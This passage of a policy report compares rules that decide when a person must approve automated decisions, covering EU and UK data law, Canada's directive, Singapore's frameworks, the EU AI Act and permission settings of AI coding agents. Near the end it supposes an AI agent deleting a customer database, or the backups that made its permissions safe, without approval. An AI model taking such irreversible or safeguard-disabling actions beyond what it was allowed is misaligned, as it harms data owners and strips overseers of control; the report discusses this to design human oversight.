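This demand for evidence is effectively a ban, because nobody yet knows how to meet it. The ban depends more on how severe a failure could be than on how much authority the AI has. A system whose errors could destroy the aircraft is excluded even if it only advises pilots, while a level 2 system that acts by itself may be acceptable if its errors could only cause inconvenience.

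### What was settled by late 2026

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262. Carmakers who follow it support a safety argument with evidence about the data, the training, the tests and the car's behaviour in use. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs.

For other industries, ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow their 2024 report. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Part 1, which ISO/IEC registered as a project in May 2024, is more important for developers because it is meant to set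 requirements, whereas the 2024 report only gives information and examples.

In aviation, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. They are a response to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects them to keep safety at its current level. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal, aimed at AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The rules were still a proposal in September 2026, according to an EASA conference paper from that month.

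In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to level 3, where the person may be far away or absent. The maker of such an aircraft can't rely on a pilot to step in, so it will have to show that the automation can handle its own failures.

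## Should a human decide even where the machine is more accurate?

So far, the value of a human check has depended on the losses it prevents. By that standard, an organisation should let software decide alone once a person would no longer improve the results. But when a decision affects someone's liberty or livelihood, many lawyers and philosophers argue that a person should sometimes make it even if she makes more mistakes than the software. They appeal to the dignity of the person affected, the need for someone to answer for the outcome, or the legitimacy of public power.

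A machine can be more accurate than a human only where there is a right answer to compare with. Software can be right or wrong about whether a payment was fraudulent or whether a released prisoner will commit another crime, but nobody can check its answer to how many years in prison a burglary deserves. Huq (2020) argues against a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision*, but would still keep machines away from decisions with an ethical component and from those with too little historical data. The dispute is mostly about decisions that combine a prediction with a moral judgment, such as bail, parole and some welfare cases.

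### Dignity: being judged as an individual

Suppose a claimant missed three appointments at the job centre because she was caring for her dying father, and the form had no box for that. In past cases, people who missed three appointments were usually not looking for work, so one complaint is that software will get her case wrong. This complaint is about accuracy, and the agency might fix the problem by adding a box.

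Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can provide "individual justice", which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Better data can't resolve this objection, because software trained on past cases assesses the claimant by what other people did, even when its conclusion about her is correct. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly argues that courts that use predictive algorithms replace careful evaluation of the individual with knowledge about populations, which conflicts with the law's commitment to individualised justice. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that relying too heavily on quantifiable data changes the decision itself. For example, an agency that meant to assess whether the claimant had made an honest effort ends up counting her appointments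 instead.

Huq replies that people generalise too. An experienced official remembers other claimants who missed appointments, and good judgment often depends on such memories. Governments require seat belts because of statistics about whole populations, so Huq sees no obvious objection to using statistics for predictions about bail or parole.

He accepts that blame for a past act is different. Suppose 95% of claimants with a certain pattern of bank deposits had hidden income, and the agency fines everyone with that pattern. An honest claimant with the pattern is fined too, and her honesty could not have changed the evidence. Such fines don't deter cheating, because staying honest doesn't protect claimants from them. This seems to be the most persuasive part of the dignity argument, but it is a reason to require evidence about her own conduct, such as payslips, which software could also check.

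Meeting a human decision maker can also be humiliating. Huq points out that officials in crowded welfare offices and courts may judge people hastily or dislike them. Users of the therapy program Woebot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and Huq suggests that some welfare claimants might feel the same about an automated interface.

These replies leave one claim unanswered, that condemning someone requires understanding her excuse. It has a lot of force when a court decides how much blame a person deserves, but very little when an agency works out whether she has paid contributions for enough weeks. Binns also warns that officials may apply human judgment unevenly. If they look closely only at the cases of people who know how to complain, everyone else gets less individual justice.

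### Accountability: someone must answer for the decision

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold manufacturers and operators responsible for machines because they can know and control what the machines will do. If a machine keeps learning in use, it may do things that nobody who built or operated it could have predicted. Blaming those people would then be unjust, and blaming the machine makes little sense. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, describes a related problem that John Danaher calls the "retribution gap". After a machine harms somebody, people want someone punished even though nobody deserves it.

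Nyholm thinks such gaps are much rarer than these arguments suggest. If you choose to use a device you know is dangerous and random, you are responsible for the harm it does, even though you couldn't predict it. Responsibility would disappear only if the machine acted independently of people, and he argues that today's automated cars and weapons are better understood as collaborating with the humans who start, supervise and manage them. An agency that adopts unpredictable software has chosen to take that risk, which is a good reason to hold it responsible. It may still be hard to find one employee who deserves the blame when many people each contributed a little.

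Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and appreciate their moral responsibility for its effects.

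If officials would regard contradictory records as a reason not to cut someone's benefits, software that cuts the benefits anyway fails the first condition. A director would help to meet the second condition if she knew the software's error rates, could switch it off and knew that she would answer for it, but a clerk who approves cases without understanding them wouldn't help. Accountability therefore requires an identifiable person with real power over the system, but that person doesn't have to approve each decision.

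### Legitimacy: the authority to decide

People who defend human decisions on grounds of legitimacy ask more of public bodies than of private companies, because a defendant can't choose another criminal justice system the way a customer refused a loan can try another bank. They hold that the law must have given the decision to whoever makes it, and that the person affected must get reasons and a chance to challenge them.

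A legislature could authorise a machine to apply the law, so the need for authorisation doesn't by itself require a human judge. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new democracy in 2030 in which human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model called "Judge.AI" applies them and can give people advisory opinions before they act. Kieffaber assumes that AI has become far better than the median U.S. federal judge at interpreting legal texts, and argues that textualists, who want judges to follow the words of a statute, would then have to welcome Judge.AI. However, human discretion lets the law adapt to cases legislators didn't foresee, and limits legislators' power. Huq acknowledges this benefit but thinks other institutions could provide it.

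He is also sceptical of the demand for reasons. Public bodies often give none, for example when the U.S. Supreme Court declines to hear a case. With software, people supply the reasons in advance when they choose its goals and data, and an official can't easily bend those reasons later to favour a friend. But those are reasons for having a rule, and the claimant who missed her appointments needs to know why the rule went against her. Otherwise she can't tell whether to send in a letter from her father's doctor. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge such decisions, modelled on due process, and consider a challenge meaningless without an explanation.

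### The case for the better decision

People also have a complaint when they get a worse decision because a human made it. Flint, Michigan, had a machine learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city stopped using it in 2018 under community pressure and went back to human decisions, which found far fewer defective pipes. That choice harmed the residents who kept their bad pipes for longer.

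Huq also cites a 2016 study of domestic violence cases by Richard Berk and colleagues, who estimated that machine-led release decisions could reduce the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%. The people whom released defendants might harm don't appear at the hearing, so a procedure designed only around the defendant's dignity can easily overlook them. However, other researchers doubt that anyone can predict violence by individuals.

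Volokh argues in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that we should judge a decision maker by its output and ignore how it produced that output. He proposes a test in which a program competes with, say, ten average human performers on ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which are the program's. The program would count as an adequate substitute if it did at least as well as the average performer. For legal opinions, the panel would judge which are most persuasive. A court could begin by letting the program draft opinions, then "promote" it to judge if human judges consistently adopted its drafts.

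This is a reasonable way to compare the quality of legal work, but if developers select a program for persuasiveness, it may get better at persuading without getting better at law. Volokh treats fact-finding separately. He also says that AI judges would have to write opinions explaining their decisions, and that adopting them would probably require amending constitutions. So he effectively accepts much of the legitimacy argument, but denies that the reasons have to come from a human mind.

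Adding a human reviewer can also make an accurate system worse. Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate. His other main example is less convincing. After the U.S. Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple set of rules, advisory in 2005, the gap between lenient and harsh judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. But inconsistent sentences are not the same as wrong predictions, and he admits that disparity alone doesn't prove an arrangement is flawed.

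Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that uses sound data and meets common standards of performance. His argument is strongest for predictions and weaker where a reviewer has new evidence, because correcting a false record is very different from overruling a risk score on a hunch.

### Do people find automated decisions fair?

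According to much of the research, people obey the law partly because they consider its procedures fair, although Huq notes that recent work has challenged this. Courts therefore have a practical reason to care whether the public considers automated decisions fair.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which lay people judged the fairness of legal proceedings. The scenarios varied in whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to understand. Other things being equal, participants considered the human judge fairer, but in some circumstances they considered an algorithm's procedure no less fair than a human's. According to the National Center for State Courts (2023), a hearing may do more than a clear explanation to make an algorithm's decision seem fair.

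Human involvement can also make people see algorithm-assisted decisions as being as fair as human ones. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Human review eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human barely examined the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among some others.

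That result should worry anyone who uses perceived fairness as evidence that a procedure is fair. If a minimal check satisfies most people, a court can gain public approval by adding a judge who changes nothing. Participants evaluated descriptions, however, and a defendant who watches a judge spend a minute on his case might react differently. Attitudes may also change as people get used to automated decisions. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests the public may eventually demand that governments use AI.

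### What European and British law require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The law therefore often allows a machine to decide first, as long as a person is available to intervene afterwards.

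The EU's data protection authorities advise that token human involvement, such as an employee signing each decision, doesn't stop a decision from being "solely" automated. They say the person must have the authority and competence to change the result.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and the lender then refused her the loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, whereas Huq had read it as a right to opt out. The ruling follows the same logic as the EDPS's advice to treat a system as acting alone if people rely on it heavily enough.

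A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which of her data the check had used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must submit them to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

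The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act generally lets organisations make significant decisions solely by machine, meaning with "no meaningful human involvement", but sets stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The British rule therefore relies more openly on appeal than the EU rule, which prohibits such decisions with some exceptions.

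### When the human is there in name only

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, which fits the many experiments in which people caught few of an algorithm's errors. The policies can therefore do harm by making it easier for governments to justify using faulty algorithms. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before the agency adopted the system.

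A human who is only nominally in control can also end up with the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and the nearest operator similarly protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where blame fell heavily on operators who had to work with confusing instruments. Similarly, after a fatal crash in 2016 involving a Tesla in "autopilot" mode, Nyholm reports that the company stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

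These findings affect the three arguments differently:

| Argument | Must a person decide beforehand? | Can an appeal satisfy it? | What a nominal human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Yes, if the decision assigns blame or weighs an excuse | Sometimes, if someone looks at the case afresh before serious harm occurs | Defeats it, because nobody has understood the case |
| Accountability | No, if an identifiable person answers for the system | Partly, because an appeal corrects the case but may not reach whoever runs the system | Makes things worse by shifting the blame |
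| Legitimacy | Only if the law reserves the decision for an official | Usually, if the person gets reasons and the reviewer can reverse the decision | Hides who really decided |

Someone who cares about any of the three should prefer openly automated decisions with a real chance of appeal over decisions made by a person who signs whatever the software proposes.

### A prison sentence

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence. The trial court had referred to his high risk, and its files included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis couldn't examine how the program calculated his scores. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. In *Artificial Administration in Action*,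 Daly sees the ruling as an attempt to fit such software into the moral judgment that sentencing requires.

That judgment is still necessary when predictions improve. Suppose a program gives each of 100 offenders a 40% risk of committing another crime within a year of release. Keeping all of them in prison for an extra year prevents 40 from reoffending in that time and detains 60 who would not have. A more accurate program divides the same people into 50 with a 70% risk and 50 with a 10% risk. Detaining only the first group prevents 35 people from reoffending and detains 15 who would not have. The second program is clearly better, but its predictions don't settle whether preventing 35 people from reoffending justifies an extra year in prison for 15 others, or whether it is ever right to punish someone for a crime he hasn't committed yet.

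A human judge should decide before the sentence begins, because an appeal can correct a mistake but can't give back the months a prisoner has already served. To keep the judge's role from becoming nominal, a court could have her decide what punishment the crime deserves before she sees the machine's score. The legislature could then let the score influence only certain choices, such as whether to replace prison with supervision.

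A review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that AI tools have had a modest effect or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges who always follow the software may therefore not be the main problem, but the finding also means that a court can buy a more accurate program without getting more accurate decisions.

### An unemployment claim

Nevada planned to use AI to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the tool would read hearing transcripts and evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying a claim. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign the decision if she agreed.

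People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a one-hour hearing produces about 9,000 words, which take more than half an hour to read. A referee who wasn't at the hearing can't compare the draft with the transcript in five minutes. She may catch an obvious mistake, but the claimant would receive a decision signed by someone who probably hadn't considered the evidence. If the decision was wrong, the referee would be the obvious person to blame.

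It would be better to separate the parts of the decision. Software can decide alone whether a claimant earned enough last year, especially if it is more accurate than officials, because the answer depends on a fixed set of facts. A referee should decide whether she had a good reason to leave her job, because the answer may depend on circumstances that nobody listed in advance. The referee should do this before the agency refuses the claim, and needs enough time to do it.

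For the automated part, the agency can rely on appeals if they correct more errors than they create. Huq doubts that they will. In one of his examples, an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and a conscientious official discovered the mistake. Huq worries that a right to human review would also attract people whose claims the software had correctly refused but who might persuade a reviewer. He also worries that wealthier or better-informed people would appeal more often.

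Whether he is right depends on the numbers. Suppose software handles 10,000 claims and makes 300 errors, 200 of which are wrongful refusals, while officials would have made 600 errors:

| | Many wrongly refused people appeal | Few do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused claimants who appeal | 100 | 40 |
| Errors corrected, if reviewers catch 80% | 80 | 32 |
| Correctly refused claimants who appeal | 300 | 600 |
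| New errors, if reviewers wrongly reverse 10% | 30 | 60 |
| Total errors after appeals | 250 | 328 |

In the second column, appeals increase the total number of errors, as Huq feared. But they reduce wrongful refusals from 200 to 168, and a refusal that makes someone lose her home is much worse than a payment to someone who didn't qualify. The agency can also improve the numbers by explaining each refusal in plain language and saying which document would change the result, so that more people with a good case appeal.

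Stopping benefits that someone already receives calls for more caution. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cuts off welfare payments, because people may have nothing to live on while they wait for an appeal. Software can identify the cases if the agency keeps paying until a person has heard the claimant's side, so that a mistake doesn't leave her unable to pay her rent. After a successful appeal, the agency should also recheck similar cases, so that it doesn't repeat Robodebt's mistake of correcting errors one at a time.

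## How do current rules and frameworks combine the criteria?

Governments, researchers and AI companies have written rules that use such criteria to set the human role in a given decision. Nearly all the rules depend on how much harm an error could do, and most depend on whether anyone could undo it. They differ more in how they combine the criteria. If a rule adds up points, a good rating on one criterion can make up for a bad rating on another, but if it sets ceilings, one bad rating can be enough to require a person's approval.

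### Canada adds up points

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and governs how federal departments use automated decision systems. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people and businesses. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. The department answers a questionnaire, and the score puts the system in one of four levels:

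| Level | Score | Typical impact | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0% to 25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | 51% to 75% | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76% to 100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

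A level III system also needs approval from the head of the department before it can operate, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board.

The descriptions of impact and the human roles come from the 2023 text. The Government of Canada amended the directive on June 24, 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The draft amendments, in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the dividing line between levels II and III. Under the draft, people can override the system at every level, and departments must record each override.

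The questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. As worded in *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (Government of Canada, 2025), one question asks whether the impacts of the decision are reversible, and another asks how long they could last. The risk questions don't ask for the system's measured error rate or the officers' catch rate.

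Questions about impact are worth up to 52 points, and questions about data, such as its security classification, are worth up to 55. A system that scored all 52 impact points and no others would therefore get 52 / 169 = 31%, which is level II. It could make irreversible decisions alone, even though they fit the directive's description of level IV. Few real systems would score so unevenly, but the example shows how far low scores for data can offset harmful effects on people.

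The instructions also tell departments to select the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. A department that has never studied whether a decision is reversible therefore gets the same points as one that has shown it is. Selecting the highest-scoring option would be safer for a tool meant to find risks.

### Singapore uses a grid

Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is voluntary guidance for companies. Companies use the probability and severity of harm together to choose between human approval, supervision by a person who can take over, and no human involvement.

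A grid separates errors that an average would treat alike. In an earlier example, frequent, cheap payment blocks had the same expected cost as rare, costly account closures. On the grid, the payment blocks are probable but mild and the account closures are improbable but severe, so the bank has to consider them separately.

However, the framework doesn't assign a human role to each box. It also lists other factors for organisations to consider, including whether the harm is reversible, whether the people affected can seek redress, and whether a person can feasibly take part. Two banks could therefore put the account closure in the same box and still give their clerks different roles.

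Singapore published a separate *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, also as voluntary guidance. It focuses more on what an agent can do at each step. The organisation considers which data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change them or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. It then sets checkpoints where a person must approve actions such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. Irreversibility alone can be enough to require approval.

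### The EU starts from the use

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, such as hiring and decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that the Act also requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

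These requirements mostly cover what a person must be able to do. They don't specify whether that person must approve each decision, may veto it, or only monitors the system. An agency could argue that monitoring is proportionate for a system that is rarely wrong, and a court could disagree, but the requirements contain no scale of automation levels that either could use to settle the question.

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The user of the system must not act on a match unless at least two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it, though the same lookalike may fool both of them. National or EU law can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum work if requiring it would be disproportionate.

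These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products, such as machinery, that already have their own safety rules.

### Ceilings for software security

Ghanem's preprint on software security, from July 2026, uses five criteria to set the highest automation level allowed for an action. Two are reversibility and error cost, which Ghanem calls consequence. The other three work as follows:

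- Time pressure is high if the decision window is shorter than the time a competent person needs for a review.
- Verifiability is whether something independent of the acting model can check the result.
- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker could influence the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the security system itself.

In plain words, the rule is:

| Highest level allowed | When it applies |
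|---|---|
| The machine acts alone | Undo is automatic and fast, little harm is possible, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence |
| The machine acts within limits set in advance, and a person can veto or stop it | There is no time for review and the action is either reversible or independently checkable, or the action fails just one of the conditions for acting alone |
| The machine acts after approval | The possible harm is high or undoing it is difficult, and there is time for an informed review |
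| The machine only advises | No good independent check exists, and either the possible harm or the attackers' influence is high |
| People always decide | Someone wants to change the requirements or the limits, retrain or replace a model, disable a safeguard or accept a remaining risk |

The second row covers actions that software may take at machine speed because an accountable person has approved them in advance. Time pressure alone doesn't qualify an action. For example, software may block suspicious internet addresses during an attack, as long as each block expires automatically and people audit a sample of the blocks afterwards.

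The rows can conflict. Suppose software could disconnect a payment server, staff have tested the automatic restoration, a fixed test can confirm the infection, and attackers can't influence that test. But an unnecessary disconnection would be very costly, and there is time for a review. The action fails only one condition for the software to act alone, so the second row allows it within limits. It also meets the conditions of the third row, which requires approval. Ghanem's own examples allow disconnection within limits if restoration has been tested, which suggests that reversibility should take priority, but the rule doesn't specify this.

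The paper's text and table also conflict over urgent, irreversible actions. The text forbids the machine to take them, but the table allows them if there is an independent check. The table's rule seems better because it can allow automatic reactor shutdowns.

Verifiability is the most original criterion. If the check is an AI model, Ghanem would divide the rate at which it misses the acting model's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from other sources. If it misses 30% of the acting model's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, so the two models share blind spots. A ratio near 1 indicates independence. But a check that misses 90% of both kinds also has a ratio of 1, so an organisation also needs to know the share of flaws the check catches.

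Ghanem cites a 2025 contest by DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, as evidence that some work needs no human approval. The finalists' programs, which were allowed no human help, found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those. This is good evidence for letting software search for flaws in an isolated copy, where a bad patch harms nobody, but weaker evidence for letting it patch a live system, since about two in five of the planted flaws remained unpatched.

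The framework is conceptual, and Ghanem reports no experiment with it. Each organisation decides what counts as "high" or "low", so a company that rates a day's outage as low-consequence can follow every row and still automate something its customers would want a person to approve.

### Should a company automate the job at all?

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, apply their rule to whole jobs instead of single actions. Their protocol, from a research lab at the bank Santander, has five gates, and the first one that a job fails determines the outcome:

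| Gate | The job fails if | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | Automation saves less than 15% | Keep the human role |
| 2. Unwritten know-how | The risk of losing it scores 0.70 or more | Keep the human role |
| 3. Resilience | The risk of losing it scores 0.70 or more | Keep the human role |
| 4. Regulation | The exposure scores 0.70 or more | AI acts and a person supervises |
| 5. Trust | The risk of losing it scores 0.70 or more | AI assists and a person decides |

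A job that passes all five gates still needs a weighted average risk below 0.60 to be fully automated. Otherwise, AI acts and a person supervises. For example, a job that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes every gate but still needs supervision. The average can rule out full automation for a job with several moderate risks that would each pass alone. The gates, which Canada's score lacks, prevent low scores on other risks from offsetting one severe risk.

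In the paper's examples, a company would automate invoice entry but keep people in charge of sorting technical incidents, because incident sorting scores 0.82 for loss of resilience. It would also keep senior staff for system design reviews, which depend heavily on unwritten experience.

Because the protocol checks regulatory exposure at gate 4 before trust at gate 5, more regulation can give AI more authority. Suppose customers strongly expect a human adviser, so the job scores 0.90 for trust. If its regulatory exposure is 0.60, it passes gate 4 but fails gate 5, and the adviser decides. If new laws raise the exposure to 0.75, the job fails gate 4 first, and AI acts under supervision. The protocol would avoid this if it checked every gate and applied the strictest outcome.

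Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also use reversibility in a different sense, to mean the cost of restoring human oversight. This measure helps a bank that might lose its trained clerks, but it is little help in judging whether the bank can undo a wrong account closure. A company would need both this protocol and a rule for individual actions.

The protocol also warns about processes that become almost fully automated one step at a time. The warning appears if machines do at least 80% of the work, measured by time, unless the law requires a person at some step. Suppose a loan process has five steps of equal length, and machines do all but the last, which is a clerk's check. The warning appears if the bank added the check voluntarily but not if the law requires it, regardless of whether the clerk catches any errors.

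The lab's experts chose the weights and thresholds, and they have not yet reported how the outcomes compare with what happened after real automation decisions.

### What AI developers require approval for

AI companies build approval rules into their products. OpenAI's 2025 documentation for Operator, an agent that used a web browser, described three kinds of limit, which correspond to approval, monitoring and a ban. The agent had to ask before taking actions with effects in the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The user had to keep watching while the agent worked on some sensitive sites, such as email services. The agent was meant to refuse some high-stakes tasks, such as bank transfers.

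Coding agents used simpler rules. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, Claude Code could read files without asking, but by default it needed permission to edit them or run most commands. Users could approve a type of command for future use. In its standard automatic mode, OpenAI's Codex could edit files and run commands inside its working folder but had to ask before reaching outside the folder or using the internet.

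Anthropic's rule depended on the kind of action, and OpenAI's on where it happened. Software can check both instantly, whereas reversibility often depends on facts the agent can't see, such as whether anyone has a copy of a file. But both are only rough substitutes for reversibility. Editing a file is harmless if an earlier version is saved, while deleting the only copy of a thesis causes serious harm even inside a permitted folder.

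### Stopping a welfare payment

Suppose software at a benefits agency finds that a claimant seems to have earned too much, and proposes to stop her payments. It is wrong in 1% of cases. An official could review the case within a few days, at little cost to the agency, but a wrongly stopped payment could make the claimant lose her flat. The four public and research rules for single decisions give different answers:

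| Rule | Who decides? | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | An official or the software, depending on the total score | All the risk points together |
| Singapore (2020) | Probably an official, but the agency chooses | Severity, probability and the agency's judgment |
| EU, once the duties apply | Either, with effective human oversight | The type of use |
| Ghanem | An official | Consequence, time and verifiability |

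In Canada, the result could depend on a few points. Suppose the agency's answers produce these scores:

| Risk area | Maximum | The agency's score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 5 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 5 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 40 |
| Data | 55 | 25 |
| Total | 169 | 95 (56%) |

At 56%, the system is at level III and an official must make the final decision. But the tool also includes 41 questions about how the agency manages the risks, worth up to 77 points. If the agency earns at least 80% of those points, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score, leaving about 81 points, or 48%. If the level follows this reduced score, as the scoring rules imply, the system moves to level II and may stop payments without an official's decision.

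Some of this credit is reasonable, because a fast appeal can reduce the harm from a wrong decision. But the agency can also earn points for consultations and privacy measures, which don't help a claimant who can't pay her rent. A better rule would give credit only for measures that prevent or undo the harm in question.

Singapore's grid classifies the case as severe but improbable harm. The framework is written for companies, so a public agency could only borrow it. An agency that did so would probably choose approval, since the harm is hard to reverse and an official has time to act. But the grid would also allow it to give more weight to the 1% error rate and choose supervision.

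Under EU law, the result doesn't depend on the score or the error rate. The AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, so Article 14 will apply. That article allows the software to stop the payment before a person acts, as long as a person can oversee the software effectively, although the data protection law's ban on solely automated decisions may require more. EU law is therefore more certain to cover the system than Canada's rules at level III, but it defines the official's role less precisely.

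Ghanem wrote his rule for software security, but its criteria also fit this case. The harm is high and there is time to review, so the software may act only after approval. The official must also form her own view before she sees the recommendation. Payslips can provide an independent check of the claimant's earnings. If the case depended instead on the claimant's reasons for leaving a job, there would be no such check, and the software could only advise. None of the other three rules makes this distinction explicitly.

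The protocol of Rodríguez Arias and colleagues would probably reach the opposite result. In one of their examples, a UK loan approval job scores 0.85 for regulatory exposure, so AI acts and a person supervises. A benefits job with similar exposure that passed the first three gates would get the same result, even if a claimant could recover little after a wrong decision.

### Deleting stored data

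Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up storage space, and the agent plans to delete an old customer database. A backup exists, but nobody has tried to restore it.

Canada's directive doesn't apply to a private company. Even in a federal department, it would cover the agent only if the agent made or supported a decision about a client. Clearing out a database usually isn't such a decision, although deleting a claimant's file might be if that causes her application to fail. The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary storage work, so Article 14 wouldn't normally apply. EU data protection law requires suitable safeguards for personal data, which can include being able to restore it after an incident, but it doesn't specify who must approve a deletion. Under both the directive and Article 14, the question of scope comes before the size of the harm or whether anyone can undo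 it.

Singapore's 2026 guidance covers the agent, and permanent deletion is a reason for human approval. Ghanem's rule also calls for approval because the company can't be sure the backup works. If the company tests the backup and can restore the data quickly, his rule may let the agent act within limits. If the company quarantined the database first, the agent might need approval under Singapore's guidance only for the final deletion.

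Ghanem's last row would probably apply to deleting the backups themselves, since that would disable a safeguard. Without this distinction, an agent with general permission to delete files could remove the copies that made the permission safe.

Claude Code would ask before deleting a database, even if a tested backup existed, unless the user had already allowed such commands. Codex could delete the same database without asking if it was inside the working folder, even if no backup existed. A user who wants approval to depend on reversibility has to arrange that herself, for example by keeping anything without a backup outside the folder.

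### Have the rules changed any outcomes?

Canada has the most public evidence because departments must publish their assessments. The Open Government Portal lists several, including ones for veterans' disability and mental health benefits. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that the federal police and the employment and transport agencies have also used the process. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave 30 points to a machine-learning system for managing workload and put it at level I, so it could make decisions without direct human involvement.

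These documents show that departments fill in the questionnaire and that the score determines what they must do, but not whether fewer people receive wrong decisions as a result. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper that doesn't represent the government's official view, lists peer review and the timing of published assessments among the process's challenges and risks.

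The EU's Article 14 duties don't apply yet, so it is too early to look for results, but British experience suggests one problem to expect. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the UK's data protection authority found that employers often believed their tools only supported decisions, when in practice the tools made them with no meaningful human involvement. An employer with that belief would answer a questionnaire honestly and still get the wrong grade. Canada's directive avoids part of this problem because it also covers systems that only assist an officer, but at level III it still relies on the officer to make a real decision.

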